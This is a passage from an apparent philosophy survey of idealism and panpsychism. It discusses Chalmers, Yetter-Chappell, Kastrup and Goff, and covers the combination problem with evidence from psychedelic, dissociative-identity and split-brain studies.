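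| Cosmic idealism | one mind, which belongs to the universe or a god | Hegel, roughly | explaining how one mind yields many separate people |

Most macro-idealists are phenomenalists. On a realist version, the mental states of people and animals on Earth would have to make up a particle in a distant galaxy, and Chalmers finds it hard to see how they could.

Leibniz held that reality consists of monads, which are simple, mind-like substances without parts. Each monad perceives the whole universe from its own point of view. Monads do not act on one another, and their perceptions agree through a pre-established harmony. A stone is how a great many monads appear to others. Chalmers says this view has a flavour of micro-idealism but does not fully fit it, because human souls are also monads and Leibniz may have allowed a cosmic monad.

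In *Two comments on Chalmers classification of idealism*, Martin Korth says he thinks such awkward cases show a fault in the classification. He points out that sorting minds by size assumes they are in space, while traditional idealists put the basic reality beyond space and thought that space arose from it. Korth compares this reality to a network of points and links that has no location. If we draw the network in three dimensions, a change in the links might show up at any scale.

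Chalmers could reply that he uses his labels only to specify which minds are basic. But Korth's objection still makes explaining space an idealist's first task. Chalmers accepts that this task is formidable and that nobody knows whether it can be done.

### What could distance be?

Suppose two electrons are a metre apart and each has a simple mind. If everything is mental, some relation between the two minds must be the distance between them. The most familiar relation between experiences joins the sight of a book to the sound of birdsong in one person's total experience, but it holds within a single mind, and the electrons have separate minds. Chalmers also considers empathy, joint attention and direct perception of another's mental states. He thinks each of these comes down to what is going on in each mind separately.

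The relation would also have to behave like distance. If one electron is a metre from another, the second is a metre from the first, but one person can empathise with another who feels nothing in return. If two sides of a triangle are 3 and 4 metres long, the third must be between 1 and 7 metres, but no such rule limits how well three minds know one another.

A further constraint, if space has three dimensions, is that the distances between particles can't vary independently. A thousand particles have 499,500 distances between them, one for each pair, but 2,994 numbers are enough to fix their arrangement (three coordinates for each particle, minus six for the position and orientation of the group). The relations among a thousand minds would have to be constrained in the same way. Anyone who treats distances as basic has to accept this pattern, but a micro-idealist must also say what kind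 of mental relation could have it.

Chalmers goes through several ways out, and each has a cost:

- Space could itself be a mind that contains the particles. This brings in a cosmic mind, and someone must still explain how the small minds relate to it.
- Each particle could have an inner quality that fixes its position, like a set of coordinates. This fits badly with modern physics.
- Space might come from something more basic, as in several attempts to unify quantum theory with gravity. But most of these theories start from some other kind of space, so the problem would return.
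- Space might not be mental. The view is then no longer strictly idealism.

Causation raises a similar problem. An electron tends to repel other electrons, and a tendency seems to be more than an experience. Idealists can deny that there are basic tendencies and say that laws merely summarise what happens. Alternatively, they can accept tendencies to have experiences as basic, or adopt Mørch's view that feelings have effects by their nature.

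### One mind that contains space

Cosmic idealists can explain distance more easily. In one person's visual field, a red patch can be to the left of a green one. If a thousand points of light appear in a single field, the distances between them are all consistent because the points belong to one layout. Physical space might likewise be the layout of a cosmic experience.

Relativity complicates this answer, because people moving relative to one another disagree about which events happen at the same time. A visual field seems to present its contents all at once, and it isn't obvious whose standard of simultaneity a cosmic experience would follow.

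Cosmic idealism also fits quantum theory better than an idealism that starts with the mind of each particle, because particles in a Bell state have no complete states of their own. If the whole universe has one quantum state, a cosmic idealist can say that this state is a single experience.

A cosmic mind whose experiences only follow the laws of physics doesn't seem to reason or value anything, which Chalmers calls the austerity problem. Idealists could suppose that the mind has other thoughts too, but those thoughts might have no effect on the universe we observe. Chalmers suggests one model in which they would have an effect, where a highly intelligent mind imagines our universe in detail for its own reasons.

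G. E. Moore's 1903 objection applies here too. An experience of blue seems to be an awareness of something, namely blue. If the cosmic mind seems to perceive blue things outside itself, and there is nothing outside it, it is hallucinating. Or it might be imagining things instead of perceiving them. Another possibility is that its experience doesn't divide into a subject and an object, like the deepest kind of experience in the Indian traditions of Advaita Vedanta and Yogācāra.

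Chalmers concludes that cosmic idealism is the most promising kind of idealism and about as promising as any kind of panpsychism. He says that idealism is implausible, but that every other position on the mind-body problem is too, and that one of them must be true.

### A world woven from every point of view

Yetter-Chappell (2025) defends a realist idealism without God in her book *The view from everywhere*. She starts with Berkeley's God, who keeps a tree in existence by perceiving it, and asks which of his features are needed for this. His goodness, beliefs and intentions don't seem necessary. Removing them and keeping his sensory experiences leaves a huge unity of experiences that exists independently of people and animals. She identifies the physical world with this unity, which she compares to a tapestry.

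In *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds*, Yetter-Chappell considers a daffodil that looks yellow to her, would look purple to someone with inverted colour experience, and would look ultraviolet-striped to a bee. She sees no reason to favour one perceiver over the others, so she says all these qualities belong to the flower.

The flower can't be both yellow all over and purple all over, so she ties each quality to a point of view: the flower is yellow from one perspective and purple from another. A bundle of such qualities is one thread of the tapestry. The threads hold together through relations we know from our own experience, such as the one that binds the yellow to the trumpet shape and the one that puts the flower above its stem. On this view, physical space is the spatial arrangement of the experiences in the tapestry.

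The tapestry also contains experiences of molecules and atoms, as if from viewpoints close enough to observe them. But the yellow doesn't consist of molecules. Yetter-Chappell says laws connect the arrangement of the molecules to the yellow, much as laws connect brain states to pains in dualism. Under different laws, the same molecules could have occurred without any yellow.

On this view, when lightning sets fire to a tree, the experiences from every viewpoint have to change together. If each kind of experience needs its own law, there will be an enormous number of laws, and it will be a coincidence that they agree. In *Idealism Without God*, Yetter-Chappell replies that the experiences are connected, so changing one changes the others, just as lifting one thread of a tapestry lifts the rest. Similarly, a single line across the middle of a blue circle divides both its colour and its shape.

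The blue circle is a special case because its colour fills its shape. A flower's ultraviolet pattern could fade while the yellow that people see stayed the same, so belonging to one flower does not make all its qualities change together. How they change depends on the petal's chemistry. Yetter-Chappell could appeal to laws that connect molecules to colours, but she would need such laws for bees, bats, people and every other possible kind of perceiver. She also suggests that higher-level laws coordinate all the separate ones, which explains why they agree but does not reduce their number.

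### When a person perceives a cup

Yetter-Chappell thinks that when she sees a blue cup, the cup's blueness from where she is sitting is a strand of the physical world that also becomes part of her mind. This resembles James's room, which belonged both to a house and to the reader's life. But James thought such shared elements were neutral, while Yetter-Chappell thinks they are experiences.

The rest of the world doesn't enter her mind along with the blueness. The relation that unites experiences would therefore have to be non-transitive, like "shares a wall with". The middle house in a terrace of three shares a wall with each of its neighbours, but the neighbours share no wall with each other. In the same way, the cup's blueness is united with her headache and with the far side of the Moon, but the headache and the far side of the Moon are not united with each other.

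She thinks this explains why seeing is better than merely getting the right answer. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain, but they can often guess correctly about objects they say they can't see. Someone who sees the cup also has part of it in mind, and that part makes the belief true.

In her theory, then, a conscious state and a physical state can share a part. If we identify conscious states by what they are like, the same conscious state could still occur with no cup there, because Yetter-Chappell says that a hallucination can feel just like a perception and differ only in not belonging to the tapestry. But that particular patch of blue could not exist without the cup, since it is part of the cup.

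Pain is different again, because she thinks pains are not part of the physical world. The woman's burnt hand is part of the tapestry, but her pain exists only in her own mind. Here the theory starts to look like dualism, and Chalmers notes that such views must hold, as dualists do, either that experience has no effects or that causal closure fails. Since the hand and the pain are both mental, the theory doesn't have to explain how two different kinds of thing interact, but the causal argument doesn't depend on that difficulty.

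### Does the tapestry need someone to experience it?

Experiences usually belong to somebody, so Yetter-Chappell considers who, if anyone, has the experiences that make up the tapestry. There might be a cosmic mind that exists in addition to the experiences, a "thin" subject that is nothing over and above them, or no subject at all. She prefers the thin subject but thinks the rest of her theory is compatible with all three options.

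A published reply to the book argues that the thin subject is unstable. It would have to experience the world from every viewpoint at once, in a single act. If it does, it is a mind of enormous scope, and it is hard to maintain that it adds nothing. If it doesn't, there is no experiencer, only a name for the collection. The reply adds that something must explain why the tapestry has its pattern at any one moment, why, for example, this yellow is bound to this shape and not to a tree three miles away. Laws of nature explain how the pattern changes, but not why it is there to begin with. The reply concludes that the best explanation is a God who experiences the world as a whole.

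The point about the thin subject has some force, but "nothing over and above" is a claim about what the subject consists of, and a very large thing can still consist entirely of its parts. The argument from the pattern is weaker. Physicalists also accept that the universe started in some arrangement that the laws don't explain. If God's experience has this pattern, we can ask why God experiences this world and not another. If the answer is that God intended to create this world, we can ask why God had that intention.

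### The brain as an image of the mind

The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup calls his theory analytic idealism. He believes there is one universal consciousness and that each person is a partly separate region of it, as if the universe had a dissociative disorder. Matter, on his view, is how mental processes look from outside. The woman's brain is therefore how her mind looks to someone else, much as tears are part of how sadness looks. The activity of her neurons is what her pain looks like in a scanner, not what produces it.

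One objection is that a blow to the head changes a person's mind, so the brain seems to control the mind. Kastrup can answer that the blow is also the outward appearance of something mental, and that mental processes affect one another all the time, as when a worry disturbs a train of thought. This answer is consistent, but he and a physicalist then expect brain injuries to have the same effects, so the usual evidence from neurology can't favour either view.

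Kastrup thinks living things are how separate minds look from outside, while a stone is only part of how the universal mind looks and has no experience of its own. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, apply a similar idea to machines. They hold that a separate subject must maintain a boundary between itself and everything else, and that only an organism does this, because it continually produces its own parts. A computer relies on parts and power that others supply, so they conclude that it is not a subject, even if it pleads convincingly for its life. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, published in September 2026, takes the opposite view of what idealism implies. It argues that idealists still have to explain why a person has a rich inner life and a rock does not, and that the answer could be the way a person processes information. This argument is stronger on the narrow question of what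 follows from idealism, because Bekkers and Ciaunica's conclusion depends on the extra premise about self-producing boundaries, which a physicalist could accept and an idealist could reject.

### Psychedelic drugs and brain activity

Kastrup also thinks evidence from psychedelics favours his theory over physicalism. People who take these drugs often describe unusually intense and rich experiences. If the brain produces experience, he argues, these experiences should come with more brain activity. But if brain activity is what a mind's separation from the universal mind looks like, less activity could mean a weaker separation and a wider range of experience.

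His best-known example is a 2012 brain-imaging study led by Robin Carhart-Harris at Imperial College London. The researchers injected volunteers with 2 milligrams of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, during one scan and a placebo during another. They measured blood flow in fifteen people and blood oxygen in a different fifteen. The volunteers reported strong effects, yet the scans showed only decreases in both measures. The decreases were largest in regions that connect many parts of the brain, such as the thalamus and the cingulate cortex. People with larger decreases in one frontal region reported stronger effects.

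This result was surprising, and Kastrup was right to draw attention to it. But blood flow is an indirect measure of neural activity, and drugs that act on serotonin receptors, such as psilocybin, can affect blood vessels directly. Researchers in Zurich had reported in 1997 that psilocybin *increased* the brain's use of glucose, especially in the frontal cortex. In 2016, Carhart-Harris and colleagues found that LSD increased blood flow to the visual cortex, and that larger increases were associated with more vivid hallucinations.

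Studies of the brain's electrical activity suggest something different. In 2013, a team that included Carhart-Harris used magnetic sensors outside the head and found that psilocybin weakened the brain's rhythms over a wide range of frequencies. Rhythms can weaken without a drop in activity if their sources fall out of step. The combined signal of 100 equal sources is 100 times as strong as one source's when they rise and fall together, but typically only about 10 times as strong when they are out of step, because most of their signals cancel. The team's model attributed part of the weakening to neurons becoming more excitable.

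Later studies measured how varied the signals were by how well the recordings could be compressed, since a recording that repeats one pattern is easier to compress than a varied one. In 2017, researchers reported that recordings from people on psilocybin, LSD or ketamine were more varied than those from the same people on a placebo. In 2024, a team at Washington University in St. Louis published repeated scans of seven adults before, during and after a large dose of psilocybin. Brain regions whose activity normally rises and falls together stopped doing so, and the disruption was more than three times as great as with the stimulant methylphenidate.

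Physicalists can therefore say that a richer experience goes with more varied activity, whether or not blood flow rises. Kastrup has replied that the increases in variety are very small compared with the change in experience. But nobody has a scale for comparing the two, so it is unclear how large an increase physicalists should expect.

Physicalists also don't have to hold that more brain activity means more experience. In a generalised epileptic seizure, vast numbers of neurons fire together and the person loses consciousness. Kastrup has to explain why general anaesthetics, which reduce brain activity, don't usually cause rich experiences. He could say that people have the experiences and forget them, but this would make his prediction very hard to test. The psychedelic studies count against the crude view that experience increases with the amount of brain activity, but they give little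 reason to prefer idealism to other views.

### Realist idealism on the grid

"No experience" might mean that the woman has no experience of her own, or that there is nothing mental in or behind her body, and a realist idealist needs to separate the two. The answers below are inferences from the theories, since neither Yetter-Chappell nor Kastrup sets out a grid like this one.

| | Yetter-Chappell | Kastrup |
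|---|---|---|
| Pain or calm with no body | possible, since pains are outside the physical world | probably impossible, since a separate mind looks like a living body from outside |
| Injured body, and the woman has no experience | possible under other laws | impossible, since her living body is how her mind looks |
| Injured body, and the woman is calm | possible under other laws | not clearly excluded |
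| Injured body with nothing mental in it or behind it | impossible if the world is a tapestry | impossible |

Yetter-Chappell gives the same answers as a dualist in the first three rows, even though she thinks the body consists of experiences. Those experiences are of how the woman's body looks and feels from every angle, and none of them is her pain.

Kastrup's position on calm is uncertain because an appearance can leave things out. A car's fuel gauge gives the same reading whether the tank holds petrol or diesel, and two different states of mind might likewise look the same from outside, even in a perfect scan. Kastrup could rule out calm too by claiming that every difference in a mind shows up somewhere in its appearance, but he would need an argument for that claim.

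A micro-idealist who thinks that tiny experiences make up the woman's pain gives the same answers as a Russellian monist who thinks that quiddities are experiences.

On all these views, a stone involves experience in some way but has no point of view of its own. In Yetter-Chappell's theory, not every possible conscious state needs a physical counterpart, and a mind could have pains and moods without perceiving any world. Kastrup, by contrast, would expect any separate mind to have some outward appearance.

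### Must matter be mental?

Idealists disagree about whether their theory is true only of our world or of every possible one. Yetter-Chappell thinks some possible worlds are materialist and calls the materialist picture perfectly coherent. She argues only that ours is more likely to be an idealist world, because it would then be much as it appears. Chalmers also allows that experiences may fill the roles physicists describe only contingently. If so, a world could have had the whole physical structure of ours without any experience.

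In *The necessity of idealism* (2018), Aaron Segal and Tyron Goldschmidt define idealism as the claim that the world is mental through and through, and argue that it follows that idealism is necessarily true if it is true at all. According to Taylor, they then compare it with two rivals that are also supposed to hold necessarily, physicalism and "impurism", the view that the world is neither purely physical nor purely mental. They reject both in favour of idealism.

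Framing the debate this way puts physicalists at a disadvantage, because the mere possibility of a ghost would refute necessary physicalism, and many physicalists accept that ghosts are possible.

A lifeless world of stones with nothing mental about them seems conceivable. An idealist who uses the conceivability of zombies against physicalism needs to explain why the conceivability of this world is not an equally good argument against the view that idealism is necessarily true.

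The best available answer is that we don't really conceive of wholly non-mental objects. When people imagine a lump of rock in an empty universe, they either imagine how it would look or feel, or think of its structure and leave its nature blank. Yetter-Chappell makes a similar observation but concludes, more cautiously, that experience is the only inner nature we can understand, not the only one there could be. Her caution seems right, because what people can imagine depends on what they have experienced. Someone blind from birth may be unable to imagine colours, even though colours are possible.

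Even if idealism were necessarily true, zombies might still be possible. Every possible body would then involve something mental, but a person's body could consist of experiences that were not that person's own, as it does in Yetter-Chappell's theory. To rule out zombies, an idealist has to show that the experiences in or behind a body guarantee the person's own experiences.

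## How smaller or larger minds could make up a human mind

Many panpsychists need a similar guarantee, because they think tiny experiences make up a person's experience. William James doubted this was possible. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he imagined packing a hundred feelings together as closely as possible. Each would stay as it was, "shut in its own skin, windowless", and know nothing of the others. If the group also had a feeling of its own, that would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could deduce it from the other hundred. He also imagined twelve men who each think hard about one word of a twelve-word sentence. No one is conscious of the whole sentence.

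The combination problem is the problem of explaining how smaller minds could make up a human mind. James thought that nothing ever really combines, and that even water is only the old atoms in a new position, acting together on our senses. Few philosophers now accept this general claim, but many think he was right that minds don't combine.

### Subjects, qualities and structure

Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, divides the problem into three.

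The first part concerns subjects, the beings that have experiences. If each particle in a woman's brain is a tiny subject, it is unclear why the woman should be a subject too.

A second problem for panpsychists is the variety of qualities in human experience. People experience a huge range of colours, smells, tastes and pains, but physicists describe only a few basic properties, such as mass and charge. If each of these has one simple feeling behind it, a few feelings must somehow produce the whole range. A computer screen can display about 16.8 million combinations using dots of three colours with 256 levels of brightness each. But the red and green dots stay separate, and a patch of them looks yellow only because of how our eyes respond. The screen therefore shows how a few kinds of light can produce many experiences in somebody who is already conscious, while panpsychists have to explain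 how a few simple feelings could make up those experiences.

The third problem concerns structure. A brain is a wrinkled mass of billions of cells, but a person looking at a clear sky sees a smooth expanse of blue. If experiences fill the roles that physicists describe, we would expect them to be arranged as the physical properties are. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that experience matches the brain's information, meaning the differences in the scene that its signals track, rather than the physical layout of its cells. However, he can't see why small experiences should combine according to information when the particles that have them combine in space.

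### Goff's zombies

In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness*, Goff turned James's doubt into an argument by describing a new kind of zombie. Suppose every particle in the body of the woman with the burnt hand feels a slight pain, and she winces and cries out, but there is nothing it is like to be her. She seems no harder to conceive of than an ordinary zombie.

A panpsychist might answer that slight pains are the wrong ingredients. Goff therefore gives the particles the most helpful experiences he can think of. He imagines feeling cold and tired while smelling roast beef. His "fragmented twin" has one particle that feels cold, another that feels tired and a third that smells roast beef. The twin contains every ingredient of Goff's experience, but it still seems conceivable that nobody has all three together.

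He concludes that reasoning alone can never establish that another subject exists just because one or more subjects do. The only exception he finds is a body in which a single particle already has the person's whole experience. That would be very odd, because one particle has almost no effect on what a person does, and it is hard to see how its experience could reflect what happens in the whole body.

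| | The zombie argument | Goff's argument |
|---|---|---|
| What we hold fixed | all the microphysical facts | the same facts, plus the experiences of the particles |
| What we imagine missing | the woman's pain | the woman's pain |
| Next step | what is conceivable is possible | what is conceivable is possible |
| Conclusion | physical facts do not ground her pain | physical facts and small experiences together do not ground her pain |

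Russellian monists said that a copy of the woman with the same structure and the same quiddities must be in pain. If the argument works, they were wrong, because Goff's zombie is a possible copy that has both and feels nothing.

Panpsychists who used the zombie argument against physicalism can't easily reject the second step here. They could say that better reasoning would expose a hidden contradiction in Goff's zombies, but type-A physicalists say the same about ordinary zombies, which they deny are conceivable. Panpsychists do have one advantage, since nobody knows what particles' experiences are like. But Goff's principle covers subjects with any experiences at all, so panpsychists who appeal to this ignorance have to explain why some unknown kind of experience would be an exception.

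Goff originally contrasted minds with Lego because seven stacked bricks seem to guarantee a tower, while seven subjects who each see one colour of the spectrum do not guarantee an eighth who sees white. In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, he later accepts that someone could deny, without contradiction, that the bricks make up any further object. He now thinks the difference is that our concept of Lego is opaque and our concept of an experience is transparent. His argument therefore depends on the transparency of our concept of an experience, the same disputed assumption he uses against type-B physicalism.

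### Bonding

Goff now thinks panpsychists can accept his argument without giving up their view. The parts of a car engine make an engine only when they are connected in the right way. Likewise, a group of subjects might produce a further subject only when they stand in a special relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding. On this view, when minds combine, the smaller ones continue as before and a new one exists as well.

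Nobody knows what it is like for smaller subjects to be related in the way that would combine them into a larger one, a relation called phenomenal bonding. Goff says we should expect this, because physicists describe only mathematical and causal relations, and each of us can look inward at only one subject, so we never observe the relation between two subjects. He suggests that bonding may be what distance is in itself.

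Chalmers raises a dilemma for the idea that some relation bonds small minds into a larger one. An obvious candidate for this relation is being experienced together, as the sight of a book and the sound of birdsong are in one person. The dilemma arises if minds are bonded whenever they stand in a basic physical relation, such as being some distance apart. If minds bonded to the same mind are always bonded to each other, everything in the universe would form one gigantic subject. If they are not, each bonded pair might make its own subject, giving a vast number of two-particle minds and no human one. To produce a human mind, bonding would have to stop at roughly the edge of a brain, and no basic physical relation stops there.

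The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism* reports another worry, which Goff himself has raised. If a hidden relation is needed to explain human experience, perhaps hidden properties could explain all of it, and we would not need to suppose that particles feel anything. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because panpsychists believed in tiny experiences mainly to help explain ours.

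### Fusion

Another possibility is that the small minds cease to exist when the large one appears, which William Seager calls combinatorial infusion. The question of how coexisting small minds add up to the large one then does not arise. Mørch (2014), in *Panpsychism and Causation*, also treats combination as a process over time, in which the simple experiences cause the complex one. She thinks causes are partly intelligible because something carries over from cause to effect, in this case experience itself.

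Chalmers objects that causes do not make up their effects. On the usual view of causation, the laws could have been different, so the small minds could have existed without fusing. Zombies would then be possible under other laws, as dualists say. Mørch could reply that experiences have their effects by nature, as she says pain does.

Quantum entanglement is one example of something like fusion. When two particles are in a Bell state, neither has a complete state of its own, so a panpsychist could say that one mind has replaced two. But physicists have found no stable entanglement across a whole brain, and Chalmers points out that a brain's quantum state would have a very different structure from a person's experience.

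If experiences fuse without a matching physical fusion, the theory has trouble explaining how experience causes anything. An electron in the woman's brain seems to obey the same laws as an electron in a stone. If the electron in her brain has lost its experience and the one in the stone has not, it is hard to see how experience affects what the electron in the stone does.

### Overlapping minds

Luke Roelofs holds that two subjects can share an experience. In The Brains Blog's *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, Roelofs proposes that whenever a part of something has an experience, the whole has that same experience. If a region of the woman's brain feels pain, she feels it too, and there is only one pain. On this view, combining parts creates no new feelings, because the whole shares the feelings of its parts.

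People usually assume that experiences are private. Roelofs's doctoral thesis, *Combining Minds*, defends a weaker kind of privacy that allows a whole to share its parts' experiences. The woman's neighbour still can't feel her burn, because she is not part of him.

Roelofs uses blending to explain how new qualities could arise. Someone looking at a red patch beside a yellow one experiences two colours and can attend to either. Someone might also experience the two colours together without being able to tell them apart, and Roelofs cautiously suggests that seeing orange is sometimes like this. If so, redness may also be a blend of simpler qualities that parts of the brain experience.

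Sharing experiences is not enough to unify them, however. In Goff's fragmented twin, the whole would inherit feeling cold, feeling tired and smelling roast beef, but it could have all three without having them *together*. Roelofs therefore holds that the relation that unites experiences within one mind can also hold between the minds of its parts. Chalmers objects that we can conceive of the parts having their experiences while the whole inherits nothing. If the inheritance rule is necessary all the same, reasoning can't reveal that necessity, and panpsychists usually don't let physicalists appeal to necessities of that kind.

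### Unfelt qualities

Sam Coleman argues in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* that the world is made of qualities like those we experience, such as the red of a tomato, but that most of them are not experienced by anybody. On this view, a human mind is not made up of smaller subjects of experience. Chalmers calls the view panqualityism, and it is close to the neutral monism of Mach and James.

On Coleman's view, a mind begins to exist when a system becomes organised so that it is aware of some of its own qualities. Like functionalists, he explains awareness by what it does. James's argument against combining many subjects into one does not apply to this view, because Coleman does not build minds out of smaller subjects.

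Chalmers repeats his objection to neutral monism and says that we can conceive of "awareness zombies", with the same organised qualities but no awareness. Coleman argues that these zombies do not refute panqualityism. But if he can explain awareness by its function, a functionalist will ask why we need unfelt qualities, and Coleman has to answer that function can't explain why red looks the way it does. He therefore needs the zombie argument to work for qualities and fail for awareness. This position is consistent, but it is not obvious that we can separate how red looks from anyone's being aware of it.

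Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, points out that physicalists and dualists also have to explain how separate experiences form one unified experience. She suggests that we are all missing some key facts about how minds combine. This makes it unfair to reject panpsychism simply because it has a combination problem. But it does not restore panpsychism's advantage over its rivals. As Coleman's *Combination for Panpsychists* notes, panpsychists recommend their theory because it promises to fill the gap that physicalists leave, so a new gap seriously weakens their case.

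### From one mind to many

Believers in a cosmic mind face the reverse problem: they must explain how one mind could give rise to many separate people. Chalmers thinks this is about as hard as the original problem. Goff's principle applies here too, because he states it for "one or more" subjects. We can conceive of a cosmic mind that has the woman's pain among countless other experiences, without anyone existing who has only her experiences.

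The simplest answer is that each person is identical with the cosmic mind. The woman and her neighbour would then be identical with each other, so they should have the same experiences.

Another answer is that the cosmic mind has separate fragments, each hidden from the others. This keeps the woman and her neighbour apart, but it only restates the separation that needs explaining. Goff's *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness* more recently proposed a compromise called hybrid cosmopsychism, in which new subjects emerge as something extra, while the qualities they experience come from what was already there. We then don't need to deduce the woman's existence from the universe, but her existence depends on a further basic law, much as it does for a dualist.

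Miri Albahari denies that the universal consciousness is a subject. According to Ramm, in *Panpsychism and the First-Person Perspective*, she describes it as a consciousness that has no perspective or conditions and grounds everything else. On her view, particular subjects are networks of dispositions to appear to others in certain ways and to experience others in ways that depend on their own natures. No particular subject could exist alone.

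On Albahari's view there is no cosmic subject to divide, so Goff's principle does not apply. However, she still has to explain how a consciousness without a perspective gives rise to many perspectives, which is at least as puzzling as how a large mind gives rise to small ones. She also has to make sense of consciousness that belongs to nobody, and she draws on a tradition in which mystics say they have experienced it directly. Their reports are evidence that people can lose the sense of being a separate self, but someone who remembers such a state can't tell from the memory whether the same consciousness underlies the rest of the universe.

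### Dissociative identity disorder

Kastrup thinks psychiatry provides an example of one mind becoming many. People diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, seem to have two or more identities that take turns controlling their behavior. Kastrup argues in *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments* (2020) that because of these cases we know one mind can divide, even without a theory of how it does so, while nobody has ever seen separate minds combine. He adds that patients' belief in being several people may be an illusion, but that his argument requires only an illusion of separateness.

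The most striking evidence comes from a German patient known as B.T. *Multiple Personalities, Blindness and the Brain* (Neuroskeptic, 2015) reports that she seemed to go blind after an accident at age 20. Fifteen years later, during psychotherapy, some of her identities began to see while others remained blind. Waldvogel, Ullrich and Strasburger showed her a checkerboard whose black and white squares kept swapping colours, while electrodes recorded her brain's response. *Sight and blindness in the same person* (Strasburger and Waldvogel, 2015) reports that the response was normal in the seeing states and absent in the blind ones, and that she could switch between them within seconds. The paper suggests that her brain was blocking the signals early, possibly in the thalamus, which relays them from the eyes to the cortex.

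The results show that her blindness was more than a verbal report. They do not quite rule out a deliberate act, because some people can suppress this response by staring past the screen or letting the squares blur. The blocking in the thalamus is also a guess, since the electrodes did not measure activity there.

Other researchers have compared patients with people pretending to have the disorder. In 2012, a team led by Simone Reinders scanned 11 patients and 18 healthy people who had learned to act out two identities, as they all listened to accounts of neutral and traumatic memories. The patients' blood flow and heart rate differed between identities in ways the healthy participants did not reproduce. In 2014, a team in Zurich led by Yolanda Schlumpf found that patients' patterns of blood flow at rest differed between identities, and that actors' patterns did not match them.

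These studies count against the idea that patients are simply putting on an act. But healthy volunteers who have practised for a short time differ from patients in many other ways. *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Roepke, Priebe and colleagues, 2026) points out that in many studies every patient also had, or had recovered from, post-traumatic stress disorder, and that many papers reuse the same samples of 11 or 32 people. It also reports that most experiments failed to confirm that one identity can't remember what another has learned. This matters for Kastrup because he wants to compare the barriers between identities with the barriers between people.

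Even if the barriers are real, B.T.'s case shows one brain in different states at different times, whereas Kastrup's view requires many subjects who are conscious at once. He has cited a 1994 report by the psychologist Deirdre Barrett that some patients' identities remembered the same dream from the viewpoints of different characters. But each patient gave these accounts afterwards, and an ordinary dreamer can also remember a scene from more than one viewpoint.

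The comparison with the universe has a further gap. B.T.'s brain has pathways that could carry a signal or block it, so researchers can look for what divides her, but nobody has found anything that joins the woman's brain to her neighbour's and might be blocked. Physicalists can easily explain why she can't feel his headache by pointing out that no nerves connect them. An illusion of separateness would not be enough to explain this, because she not only believes the headache is someone else's but also does not feel it.

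### Can surgeons divide a mind?

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres of the brain. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing patients who had undergone this operation. If a picture flashes to the left of where someone is looking, the signal goes to the right hemisphere, but most people's speech depends on the left hemisphere. Patients often said they had seen nothing, while their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked out the matching object.

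One patient saw a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. His right hand chose a picture of a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When the researchers asked why, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had its own mind.

In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this conclusion. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. Both could report whether and where a shape had appeared on either side of their vision, answering aloud or with either hand. But they could not say whether two shapes on opposite sides were the same. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person.

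Gazzaniga and others replied that two minds can cooperate. Each hemisphere has some control over both arms, and one can give the other hints. Suppose the left hemisphere, which controls speech, runs silently through the possible answers, and the right hemisphere moves the head slightly at the correct one. The patient will then give the correct answer even though the left hemisphere saw nothing. Other critics pointed out that the operation leaves deeper connections in the brain intact, and that these could carry simple information such as where something is.

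These replies become less convincing as more information has to cross. Choosing between two locations takes one bit, which a single twitch could supply. Picking one object from 64 takes six bits (2⁶ = 64), so if a patient could do that quickly and reliably, hints would be a much less likely explanation. In a 2020 review, Edward de Haan, Pinto and colleagues said the evidence had not settled the question and called for more detailed tests while there were still patients to take them.

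In 2025, a team that included Gazzaniga published scans of people who had surgery to cut the corpus callosum. After a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres was far less coordinated than usual. In one patient, surgeons had left about a centimetre of the callosum at the back, and coordination was close to normal. This shows that a small amount of tissue can keep the hemispheres working together, but it doesn't show how many subjects of experience there are, because coordination can also exist between two people.

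A third possibility is that the answer is neither one nor two. The patient's mood may be united with what each hemisphere sees, while the two sights are not united with each other. Roelofs's view that minds can overlap allows for this, and so does Yetter-Chappell's idea that two experiences can each be united with a third without being united with each other.

### Where one mind stops

If surgeons cut the 200 million fibres between the brain's hemispheres one at a time, it is hard to believe that one particular cut would turn one mind into two. A review of Roelofs's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that we count minds in whole numbers, but their physical basis varies by degrees.

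Goff uses a similar point to argue that minds are everywhere. There is no exact moment when a sperm and an egg become an organism. "Tall" also has no exact boundary, but only because English speakers never settled on one, and a person still has an exact height. Goff doubts that consciousness can be vague in this way, since there either is or is not something it is like to be a thing. If nothing in nature marks a sharp boundary, the simplest rules are that subjects never combine or that they always do. Goff prefers "always" because we know that people are conscious, and it would follow that your nose, his teeth and the planet Venus jointly have a mind.

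If every collection of two or more conscious particles has its own mind, ten particles would produce 1,013 further minds. They form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 collections, from which we subtract the empty one and the ten that contain a single particle. Roelofs accepts the result but denies that it is extravagant, because counting overlapping minds adds no extra consciousness. Similarly, treating the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey as one object adds no gills or wings to the world.

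The table compares the answers for a stone, for the woman and for the woman and her neighbour taken together.

| | The stone | The woman | The two people as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonding, if distance is the bond | has a mind | has a mind | has a mind too |
| Fusion | no mind unless its particles fuse | one mind, which replaces smaller ones | no mind |
| Overlapping minds (Roelofs) | has very simple experiences | has a mind | shares the experiences of both |
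| Unfelt qualities (Coleman) | no mind | has a mind because of how her brain is organised | no mind unless organised in the same way |
| Identity with the cosmic mind | no separate mind | the cosmic mind | the same cosmic mind |
| Dissociation (Kastrup) | no mind of its own | a separate region of one mind | no mind of its own |
| Consciousness without a subject (Albahari) | unclear, though its parts may be subjects | a subject that depends on others | unclear |

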